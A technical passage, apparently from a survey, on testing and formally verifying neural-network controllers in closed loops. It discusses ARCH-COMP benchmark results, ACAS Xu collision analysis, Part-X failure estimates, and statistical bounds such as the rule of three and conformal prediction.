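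immrax builds a larger system of equations whose variables are the bounds themselves. One simulated run of this larger system then bounds all runs of the original one. The equation for r in the one-state example is a small system of this kind. immrax also assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify a control period. This can change the answer. In the one-state loop, the true maximum is 0.632 with continuous updates and 0.671 with updates every 0.1 seconds, so a limit of 0.65 holds in the first case and fails in the second. Sasaki and colleagues report that the different assumption affected the results on two benchmarks.

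### How large the benchmark problems are

The 2026 category has 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025. All the controllers are feedforward networks with at most 12 inputs, five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The table shows six of the benchmarks. The number of controller updates is the length of the run divided by the control period.

| Benchmark | Network | Width of the starting set | Length of run | Updates |
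|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 | 20 for the lead car's position, 1 for the following car's, 0.2 for each speed | 5 s | 50 |
| Unicycle | 1 layer of 500 | 0.05 for each position coordinate, 0.01 for angle and speed | 10 s | 50 |
| Attitude control | 3 layers of 64 | 0.01 for each of six states | 3 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 | 0.8 for six states, the other six fixed | 5 s | 50 |
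| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 36 for each position coordinate, 0.56 for each velocity | 40 s | 40 |
| Navigation | 2 layers of 64 | 0.2 for each position coordinate, angle and speed fixed | 6 s | 30 |

Some of the starting sets are very narrow. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, starts with its first coordinate between 9.5 and 9.55. Covering a square with sides of length 1 would take 400 proofs of this size, even with angle and speed each limited to a single narrow range. Widening those two ranges to 0.1 each would raise the number to 40,000. The quadrotor has a much wider starting set, which CROWN-Reach split into 1,024 boxes.

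Each update adds approximation error, so the number of updates matters. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has a control period of only 0.02 seconds and therefore 500 updates in 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest this high frequency as a reason why most tools struggle with it. The interval calculation for the one-state loop shows the same effect. Shortening the control period from 0.1 to 0.02 seconds raises the bound after one second from 4.84 to 5.98, and the bound approaches 6.36 as the period shrinks further, even though the true maximum falls.

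Most of these benchmarks also let the environment vary much less than the falsification benchmarks. In the automatic-transmission benchmark, a falsifier chooses the car's whole throttle signal. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car brakes with a fixed command, and only the starting state is uncertain. The unicycle benchmark has a disturbance of at most 0.0001, which JuliaReach treats as an unknown constant. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an instruction with different accelerations. Tools that can't cover every choice efficiently may assume the pilot always takes the middle one or always the worst one.

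### Recurrent controllers

Yaghoubi and Fainekos wrote in a 2019 conference paper that formal verification could not yet handle control systems with networks more general than feedforward ones, because of complexity and the growing size of the model. They concluded that such systems had to be tested instead. Formal verification can now handle some of these systems, but the published proofs are for very small ones.

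The simplest way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it, which means copying it once per time step and treating the copies as one large feedforward network. The steam condenser runs for 3,500 steps of 0.01 seconds, so its network would need 3,500 copies. Some other methods replace the recurrent network with a smaller approximation. Others pass sets through it step by step, including one in a 2025 paper that Fainekos coauthored. NNV, a tool entered in the 2025 competition but not the 2026 one, also supports recurrent networks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). But the controllers in the 2025 competition were also feedforward, and most work on verifying recurrent networks analyzes them outside a control loop.

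*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyzes the network in closed loop using hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with some additional coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. These coefficients can represent exactly whether each ReLU node is on or off. At every time step, the method stores the starting state together with the current state and combines the network's memory only with inputs that come from the same starting state. This preserves the dependence that the interval calculation loses, and for ReLU networks the resulting reachable sets are exact.

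Each node that could be on or off adds a two-valued coefficient and doubles the number of combinations. To limit this, the user sets how many nodes the method treats exactly. The method approximates the others with a triangle around the ReLU curve, much like the pair of lines in the CROWN example. If a node's input ranges from α (negative) to β (positive), the triangle's area is −αβ/2. An input range from −1 to 3 gives an area of 1.5, while a range from −0.1 to 0.1 gives 0.005. Zhang and Xu treat the nodes with the largest triangles exactly, because approximating them would probably add the most error.

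The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. The controller has 8 memory units, and the calculation covers five time steps of 0.1 seconds each. By the fifth step, nine nodes could be either on or off, which makes 512 combinations. The number of such nodes rose by about two per step, so a run of 100 steps might have around 200, which would be much harder for a solver.

The proof also applies to a learned model of the plant. Zhang and Xu trained a second recurrent network, with 4 memory units, to imitate the carts and verified the loop formed by the two networks. An error in the imitation could hide a real violation. Adding a proven bound on that error would extend the result to the original equations. The condenser would be even harder to verify, because its controller uses an S-shaped activation function, which the method would have to approximate, and its steam flow may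 vary throughout the run.

### Temporal requirements

Most reachability tools handle requirements to avoid one region and reach another. The competition adds requirements with time windows. In the pendulum benchmark, for example, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. A tool can check this by testing whether the reachable set stays within those bounds throughout the window. Nested requirements are harder to check. The magnet's requirement, for example, allows a delay after each violation of the tolerance, which is difficult to handle because different runs in the same reachable set may leave the tolerance at different times.

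Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues that handles more general STL requirements. It builds a network that takes the starting state as input and returns the robustness of the whole run. ReLUs can express the minimum and maximum in the robustness rules, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). If the plant is also represented by a ReLU network, the whole calculation becomes one large ReLU network. An ordinary network verifier can then check whether its output is negative for any permitted starting state.

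For other kinds of models, Hashemi and colleagues sample many starting states and estimate how quickly the robustness can change between them. If it changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, a sample with a robustness of 0.2 certifies all starting states within 0.05. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension. Covering the quadrotor's starting set with boxes that extend 0.05 to each side of a sample would take 8⁶ = 262,144 samples. The certificate also depends on the accuracy of the estimated rate of change. If the true rate is 8, the same sample certifies only half the distance.

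### Large networks

Researchers have verified larger networks in isolation than in closed loops. A separate yearly competition covers isolated networks, and eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Verifying even an isolated network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In a closed loop, the verifier must analyze the network in every control period, and errors from one period enlarge the input set for the next. A bound tight enough for one decision may therefore be useless after 50.

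The docking controller in the closed-loop competition has about 68,000 weights and biases, while the camera-based driving planners that Seyam and colleagues attacked have about 90 million parameters each. Reachability analysis of such a planner would also need equations for how the camera image changes with the car's position, and a bound on the network's output over all the images the camera could capture from a set of positions. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools accept only feedforward networks of modest depth with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. Work on verifying transformers has begun, but Manganaris and colleagues count large policies, including transformers and diffusion models, among the remaining bottlenecks.

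## Where do testing and verification agree and disagree?

The falsification and verification categories of ARCH-COMP have no benchmark in common, so their results can't be compared directly. But the verification tools look for violations as well as proofs, and their results show how far the two approaches agree. Outside the competition, researchers have both simulated and exhaustively analyzed the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

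### Proofs and violations on the same benchmarks

The 12 verification benchmarks contain 23 instances because some have several controllers or starting conditions. The table shows the 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues. "Safe" means a tool proved that every permitted run meets the requirement, "unsafe" means it found a run that violates the requirement, and a dash marks a missing result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
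|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| TORA, stay within bounds | safe | safe | – | safe |
| TORA, reach a goal (two controllers) | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Unicycle | safe | safe | – | safe |
| Single pendulum | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Attitude control | safe | safe | contradictory | safe |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | safe | – | safe |
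| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| Airplane | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| VerticalCAS, middle response, descent at 19.5 or 22.5 ft/s | safe | safe | – | safe |
| VerticalCAS, middle response, descent at 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| VerticalCAS, worst response, descent at 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst response, descent at 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe | – | – |
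| Quadrotor | safe | safe | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |
| Navigation, ordinary training | safe | safe | – | undecided |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| CartPole | safe for a smaller starting set | undecided | – | – |

With the specified control periods, at least one tool proved safety for each of 14 instances, and at least one found a violation in each of seven others. No tool did either for Docking or the full version of CartPole. The results list no timeouts.

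The single pendulum is the only clear conflict, and it arises because the tools analyzed different systems. The benchmark's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax assumes continuous updates. Under that assumption, a simulation from one corner of the starting set doesn't reach the required range of angles in time. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed differing results on the single pendulum and attitude control to this assumption. For attitude control, the 2026 results table lists immrax's outcome as a violation, but the accompanying text describes a successful proof. As described, the benchmark's task is to show that the requirement does not hold, which may have caused the confusion.

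The VerticalCAS results depend on how the pilot responds to an instruction. At a descent of 22.5 ft/s, three tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but it is unsafe if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The original requirement covers every permitted response, so it fails at this speed. The proof for the worst response at 19.5 ft/s covers only the acceleration that looks worst at each moment. That choice can change later instructions, so another sequence of responses might still be more dangerous.

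On three benchmarks, a tool proved the requirement only for a smaller starting set. JuliaReach's developers report simulations in which the quadrotor behaves correctly, but JuliaReach could prove this only for a starting set with 1% of the original width in each of six states, which is 10⁻¹² of the original volume. CORA proved the full set safe in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. For CartPole, CORA's proof covers 40% of the original width in each of four states, which is 2.6% of the volume.

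The docking requirement limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. At the nearest corner of the starting set, this limit is 0.403, and the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396. Some runs start within 2% of the limit, so a slightly oversized reachable set will cross it. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the tool could prove the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement's nonlinear form, but the small margin probably contributes too.

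The violations in the airplane and double pendulum benchmarks were easy to find. JuliaReach's developers started the airplane from the highest permitted value of every state variable, and it broke the requirement within seven control periods. The double pendulum, started the same way, broke its requirement within 18. These benchmarks therefore don't test whether a falsifier can find a rare failure.

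### Collisions that random simulation rarely finds

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a harder test. It tells the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. The original design looks up each instruction in a table of over 2 GB, which is too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, totaling about 3 MB, to replace it. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) concluded from simulations that the networks perform as well as the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the aircraft can't collide.

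Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under favorable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and the method can run it on each relevant one without analyzing its layers. It works backward from the collisions:

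1. Divide all unsafe states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set and the turn instruction that leads into it, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks at the corresponding grid points, and keep only the states where they would have issued that instruction.
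4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. If a starting state beyond that distance remains, simulate it with the original system, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

The search usually found a collision under the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system told it to turn back into that path. In another, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch happened when the angle to the other aircraft passed from −π to π, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

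Earlier simulations had also found some danger. Bak and Tran cite a study of 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic maneuvers and sensor noise, in which the probability of a near collision was about 10⁻⁴. Those simulations couldn't show whether the noise or the system itself was at fault. The new collisions occur with perfect sensors, so noise can't be their cause.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under their own assumptions, 150 million with both aircraft at the same altitude and 150 million with the altitude gap closing:

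| | Same altitude | Altitude gap closing |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million random simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the equipped aircraft in a collision, random simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Highest speed of the equipped aircraft in a collision, backward analysis | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the altitude gap was closing, random simulation found about one collision per 21 million attempts. Almost any tester would have stopped long before running that many. Most of the collisions it found involved a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder, so a tester might have concluded that faster equipped aircraft were safe.

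This comparison shows the limits of uniform random sampling but not of falsification in general. Bak and Tran didn't try an optimizer that minimizes the distance between the aircraft. They also sampled the full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the equipped aircraft. Sampling only speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, which make up less than 5% of that range, would have been a stronger test of simulation.

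The backward analysis also proved that the system with rounding is safe when the equipped aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Checking 3.7 million cases took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof doesn't extend to the original system, whose networks may give a different instruction between two grid points.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. When two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet per second, so they can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. The collisions it found are still valid, because the aircraft are too close at the moment of a check. Bak and Tran mention established methods for covering the time between checks, but their proof doesn't use them.

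### A system that only testing has covered

All the reported results for the steam condenser with its recurrent controller come from testing, and the verification category doesn't include this system. The 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues contain neither a counterexample nor a proof for it, although gradient descent and FReaK had found counterexamples in earlier years.

Verifiers need the plant's equations in explicit form. The organizers of the verification category supply these as plain functions, but someone who wants to verify an industrial Simulink model must first extract its equations and show that they match the original.

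### Why a simulated violation is not yet a proof

A simulator only approximates the solution of the plant's equations. In the one-state loop dx/dt = −x + w, with w = 1 and x(0) = 0, the exact state after one second is 0.632. Forward Euler, the simplest numerical method, repeatedly adds the current rate of change times the step length to the state, and with steps of 0.1 seconds it gives 0.651. If the limit on x is 0.64, the simulation shows a violation although the real loop stays below it.

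This error matters for Yaghoubi and Fainekos's feedforward example, which has a robustness of −7.7 × 10⁻⁷. In the one-state loop, forward Euler would need steps of about four millionths of a second to bring its error below 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the rate of change four times per step, achieves this with steps of 0.1 seconds. Whether such a small violation is credible therefore depends on the simulator's method and settings.

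It also matters whether the small number came from x₁ crossing zero or from x₁ failing to settle below 0.1. If it came from the crossing and x₁ later rose well above 0.1, a tiny numerical error would hardly matter. If x₁ exceeded 0.1 by less than a millionth, numerical error in the simulator could have caused the apparent violation. The highest value of x₁ after the 7 seconds allowed for settling would distinguish these cases.

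Sampling in time can also create false violations, because simulators record signals only at separate moments. For an "eventually" requirement, the tester may miss a brief moment between samples when the system met the requirement, and so report a violation. For an "always" requirement, sampling can hide a brief violation but can't create one.

The black-box tool FalCAuN ran into this problem in the competition. The requirement CC4 states that at every moment of the first 65 seconds, there must begin, within the next 30 seconds, a five-second stretch during which the last two of the five cars are at least 8 apart. FalCAuN placed its control points five seconds apart. Suppose the gap is large enough only from second 12 to second 18. The stretch from second 12 to second 17 is then suitable, but of the samples at seconds 10, 15 and 20, only the one at 15 has a large enough gap, so a check based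 on these samples finds no suitable stretch. The competition's validator could not confirm FalCAuN's violations of CC4. FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between samples, but this prevents such errors only when the temporal operators aren't nested.

For the engine requirement AFC27, the throttle must stay below 61.2 degrees. The validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs that were just under this limit because the competition's file format stores only a limited number of digits, and the exported throttle was rounded to exactly 61.2. Khandait and colleagues conclude that the validator and the participants were both correct. The rounding matters because the engine's controller switches from normal to power mode at 61.2, so the rounded input tests a different part of the controller.

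This kind of error will probably recur, because many violations require an extreme input and optimizers push values toward the permitted limits, where rounding can put them out of range. Saving the exact binary values would avoid the problem.

### What the competition checks

Since 2021, the falsification organizers have checked submitted counterexamples with an independent tool. It tests whether the input stays within its permitted range, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness matches that verdict. A second run is a useful check because participants use different computers and Simulink versions.

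This validation still has large gaps. The validator doesn't yet support the F-16 or the category's synthetic models. It also didn't confirm the results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA on the levitating magnet, and Khandait and colleagues don't explain why. Part-X reported violations of the engine requirements AFC27 and AFC29 in all ten trials for each, but the validator confirmed none of them, again without a stated reason. An unconfirmed result may still be correct, as the rounded throttle shows, but it is weaker evidence.

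Confirming a result only means running a second simulation, which can make the same error as the first if both use the same numerical method and step length. Ruling this out requires computing an error set around the run, as verification tools do to prove a violation.

Rounding errors can affect verifiers too. Bak and Tran point out that some network analysis methods lose their guarantee because computers store numbers with limited precision. A bound that should be 0.5000001 may come out as 0.5, and a tool could then accept a false proof. Bak and Tran's own analysis avoids this problem in the network calculation because it only runs the network.

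### How tools combine the two

Three of the four current verification tools search for violations as well as proofs. For most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA computes a set around that run to confirm the violation because, as its developers write, "simulations are not sound". If no run violates the requirement, CORA attempts a proof. This order saves time because CORA can skip the proof attempt once it confirms a violation. Each of CORA's seven disproofs took less than 7 seconds, while its slowest successful proof took almost 7 minutes.

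JuliaReach also confirms violations by computing a set around a single run, but its users choose the starting point. CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier that samples runs at random, and the violations it reports are based on ordinary simulation. All three tools gave the same verdicts on the four unsafe instances they all analyzed, so the extra confirmation did not change the results. It would matter more for a violation as small as the one in the feedforward example.

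Verification can also direct the search itself. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, use reachability analysis to discard safe behaviors, so that a falsifier can concentrate on the rest. Their controllers are ordinary programs with "if" statements. A program with four branches can take 4¹⁰, or about a million, different paths through ten control steps. RampoNN handles them as follows:

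1. Compute the range of commands that each branch can issue.
2. Build a tree of possible branch sequences, with one level for each control step.
3. Use a neural-network model of the plant to bound the states that a sequence can produce, and a second network to bound the robustness of the STL requirement.
4. If the lowest possible robustness is positive, discard the sequence and everything that follows from it. If the highest is negative, mark it as unsafe. Otherwise, extend it by another step.
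5. Search the remaining full-length sequences with S-TaLiRo for an actual violation.

Step 4 works only if the bounds are tight, because loose bounds almost always include zero. Tsujio and colleagues therefore build both networks with Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted sum of simple curves, and its value on its interval always lies between its smallest and largest weights. The weights therefore give bounds without splitting the calculation into cases by which nodes are on or off.

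On a model of a car engine, the computed set for a large Bernstein network had about 20 times the volume of the region that random samples covered. For a ReLU network with the same layers, the ratio was about 18,700. The text of *RampoNN* gives the Bernstein excess as 19%, but its table gives 1,900%, which fits the listed volumes. The Bernstein bounds are therefore far tighter than the ReLU bounds, but still loose.

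Tsujio and colleagues compared RampoNN with three alternatives on the engine and a water tank, for 2 to 10 control steps and up to three hours per run. S-TaLiRo, used by itself, found none of the violations that required long sequences. The ReLU version of RampoNN discarded almost nothing and ran out of time. An earlier tool that refines the tree without network reachability found some violations. RampoNN found the most, and only it found the long sequences in the engine at 10 steps. The paper reports a speed-up of up to 98.27%. If this means a reduction in running time, RampoNN was about 58 times faster in the best case.

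They also used RampoNN to repair the engine's control program. RampoNN took 40 seconds to find a violation in a version without branches. They then added a branch to limit high speeds, and RampoNN found a new violation in the transition to that branch in just over a minute. It found none in a third version after 17 minutes.

The printed program for the third version is the same as the one listed for the engine benchmark, where RampoNN did find violations, and Tsujio and colleagues don't say what differed. They also describe all sequences as proven safe, but mention that they had to search a few uncertain ones with S-TaLiRo. That search found no violations, which doesn't prove those sequences safe.

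The guarantee for the discarded sequences depends on the plant model. Tsujio and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the difference between the neural network and the real plant. If the actual difference is larger, RampoNN may discard a sequence that contains a failure. The method would also need changes for a neural-network controller, because each ReLU node acts like an "if" statement, so even a small network could have far too many branches.

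The table compares the main approaches. Their conclusions are all about a model of the plant, so an error in that model affects all of these conclusions.

| Approach | What it can conclude | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Search by simulation | A particular run violates the requirement in the simulator | It can miss rare failures, and integration error, coarse sampling or rounding can create a false violation |
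| Simulation with a computed error set | A particular run violates the requirement according to the model's equations | It gives no verdict if the violation is smaller than the error set |
| Forward reachability | Every permitted run satisfies the requirement | It often gives no verdict on safe systems, and rounding inside the tool can invalidate a proof |
| Backward analysis with rounded states | The system with rounding is safe at the checked moments, or a replayed run of the original system fails | The proof doesn't cover the original controller or the time between checks |
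| Falsification guided by reachability | The discarded behaviors are safe, and a particular run among the rest fails | It can discard a real failure if the plant model is less accurate than assumed, and can miss failures among the rest |

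## What does a search that finds nothing show?

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Even 1,500 simulations test only 1,500 of infinitely many inputs, and the next one could reveal a failure. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) see this as a major reason why falsification has no place in certification procedures. Random tests can still give an upper bound on the failure rate if the tester draws the inputs independently from a fixed distribution.

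### The rule of three

Suppose each random test fails with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, the tester can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

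If a system passes all 100 tests, its failure probability is below about 2.95%, with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that the method gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

On the steam condenser, 50 runs of random sampling, with about 600 simulations each, found no failures. If all 30,000 simulations were independent, the failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000. However, Yaghoubi and Fainekos started all their experiments from the same random seed, so some inputs may have been repeated. In the worst case, if every run used the same 600 inputs, the results would show only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 200.

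Gradient search nevertheless found a violation in every run. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to the share of random inputs that fail, because a counterexample shows only that at least one permitted input fails. Suppose the steam flow consists of 12 constant pieces, and a violation requires each piece to lie in a particular third of its range. A random draw has a 1 in 3¹² (531,441) chance of meeting this condition, so 30,000 draws would all miss it about 94% of the time. A gradient search can move all 12 pieces toward the right third at once.

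The generator can even have zero probability of producing a failing input, for example if the system fails only on smoothly varying flows and the generator produces only piecewise-constant ones.

### Why steered tests can't simply be counted

The rule of three doesn't apply to simulated annealing, CMA-ES or gradient descent, because each new input depends on earlier results. A search stuck in a local minimum may run hundreds of simulations on nearly identical inputs, which provide little more evidence than a single test.

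Whole searches can be independent, though. When they are, the rule gives an upper bound on how often another search with the same method and budget would find a failure, but not on the share of inputs that fail.

*Importance sampling* lets a tester steer tests and still estimate a failure probability. The tester chooses a distribution q that favors suspicious inputs and weights each result by p/q, where p is now the density of the original distribution. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses these weights and a fitted model to help choose q.

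For example, suppose failures fill 0.01% of the search box, all within a corner that makes up 0.1% of it. The tester runs half of 1,000 simulations in that corner and spreads the other half over the rest of the box. About 50 simulations fail, a raw failure rate of 5%. But each simulation in the corner has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate for the whole box is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%.

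The distribution q must cover every part of the failing region, as *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states. The weights can't make up for failures that q never samples. Failures that q samples only rarely are also a risk, because a small number of simulations may miss them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that standard estimates are correct on average, but that any single estimate is hard to trust when simulations are few. It proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of simulations.

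Without steering, estimating a small probability takes many more tests than setting an upper limit on it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), plain random sampling needs about 10ʳ⁺² simulations to estimate a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10%. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about a million simulations, while the rule of three needs 30,000 passed tests to set an upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

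### How Part-X estimates the failing region

Part-X steers its simulations toward failures and also estimates how much of the search box fails. It starts with the whole box as one region:

1. Simulate inputs spread over the region and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness values.
2. Add simulations where this model expects the largest improvement on the lowest robustness found so far.
3. Use the model to compute a range of plausible robustness values at many points in the region. If all these ranges lie above zero, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If they all lie below zero, classify it as violating.
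4. Otherwise, cut the region in half along a randomly chosen dimension and treat each half in the same way.
5. Spend some further simulations on classified regions, mainly where the model still considers a violation likely, and reopen a region if its classification no longer holds.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or every region is either classified or too small to cut. Then use the models to estimate the failing share of the box.

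In step 3, a predicted robustness of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a 95% range from 1.04 to 4.96, entirely above zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the range starts at −0.92, so the region remains undecided. Part-X fits a separate model to each region because a single smooth model would blur any jumps in robustness.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove probabilistic limits on the volume that Part-X classifies wrongly. The proof assumes that the robustness is smooth within each of a set of regions, that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known, and that the model fitted to the initial samples passes cross-validation, which checks its predictions on data left out of the fit. In practice, Part-X must estimate these parameters from the simulations.

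They tested it on the F-16 model, whose inputs are three starting angles. They ran 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations at each starting altitude and compared them with 250,000 random simulations. The paper's table seems to list absolute volumes, so the shares below are those volumes divided by the volume of the competition's box of starting angles. The resulting shares are consistent with the number of failures that random sampling found.

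| Starting altitude | Part-X searches with a violation | Random sets of 5,000 with a violation | Failing share, Part-X | Failing share, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.015% | 0.007% |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.013% | 0.002% |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.010% | none found |
| 2,350 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.00001% | none found |
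| 2,400 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | none found |

At 2,338.4 ft, all 250,000 random simulations passed, and the lowest flight cleared the ground by 0.07 ft, but Part-X found flights that went 0.04 ft below ground level. The rule of three limits the failing share to 0.0012%, so Part-X's average estimate was at least eight times too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but this one shows that the model had become inaccurate for such a small region.

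### The guarantees in the 2026 competition

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 falsification competition to report probabilistic guarantees. Khandait and colleagues list its 95% bounds on the share of inputs that fail but decline to analyze them in depth. Random sampling provides a check on these bounds, because the average number of simulations it needs to find a failure implies a failing share. For AT52, the second-gear requirement, an average of 74.1 simulations implies a share of 1.3%. The table compares the bounds with these implied shares for the prescribed input format, in which Part-X and random sampling search the same signals. CCx is the requirement that all five cars in a line keep their distance.

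| Requirement | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Share implied by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | below 0.02% |
| AT2 | 10 of 10 | 12% to 28% | 5.3% |
| AT51 | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% | 4.9% |
| AT52 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| AT54 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% |
| AT6b | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 20% | 0.21% |
| CC4 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% |
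| CC5 | 10 of 10 | 21% to 59% | 2.7% |
| CCx | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| Magnet (NN) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 14% | 0.36% |
| Condenser (SC) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.0027% | not reported |

The shares implied by random sampling are uncertain by roughly a factor of two, because most are based on only ten violations. Even so, Part-X's bounds are clearly wrong for six of the ten requirements that have both figures. They are too high for AT2, AT51, AT6b and CC5, and they are zero for AT52 and CCx, although Part-X found violations of both in every trial.

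The number of inputs is a likely reason. The F-16 problem has three inputs, and its estimate for the largest failing region matched the one from random sampling. The condenser problem has 20 inputs in its prescribed format. Each undecided region receives 20 new simulations, so a budget of 2,000 simulations covers at most 100 regions. Splitting each input's range in two would produce about a million. Pedrielli and colleagues name higher dimensions as a topic for future work.

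The way the bounds are computed may hide such errors. In the F-16 experiments, the bounds come from the spread of the estimates over repeated searches. If the competition's bounds are computed the same way, ten searches that all make the same modeling error will produce a narrow interval around a wrong value.

The condenser's upper bound of 0.0027% therefore deserves little weight. If the 20,000 simulations (ten trials of 2,000) had been independent random tests without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.015%, more than five times as high. The tighter bound comes from the model's assumptions.

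Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero in six cases, counting the two input formats separately: the condenser and AT51 in the free format, CC4 in both formats, the F-16, and the engine requirement AFC33. Other methods have found violations in all six. On the F-16, four methods each found violations in all ten trials, but these results are unvalidated.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction gives an upper bound on the probability of failure without a model of the robustness function. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) states the underlying result, which requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

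Suppose a tester simulates 99 such runs and is about to simulate one more. Each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the lowest robustness, so the chance that the new one scores below all the others is at most 1 in 100. If the lowest robustness among the first 99 is 0.03, the tester can predict that the next run will score at least 0.03. Predictions made this way are right at least 99% of the time.

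For the same 99 passed runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence. The conformal figure is lower because it is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn. The rule of three uses a higher bound to allow for an unlucky set, which can make the system look safer than it is.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to closed loops with neural-network controllers. It simulates each loop from random starting states with random disturbances, and checks whether the runs reach their goal without entering an unsafe region. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size or smoothness, but it depends on the distribution of runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), for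 example, certifies a controller only for the distribution that this controller generates.

If conditions change after the tests, the runs are no longer exchangeable. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses an adaptive version that updates its safety margin as new observations arrive. The adaptive version's guarantee holds only on average over time, so failures could still cluster just after a change.

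### Random disturbances and adversaries

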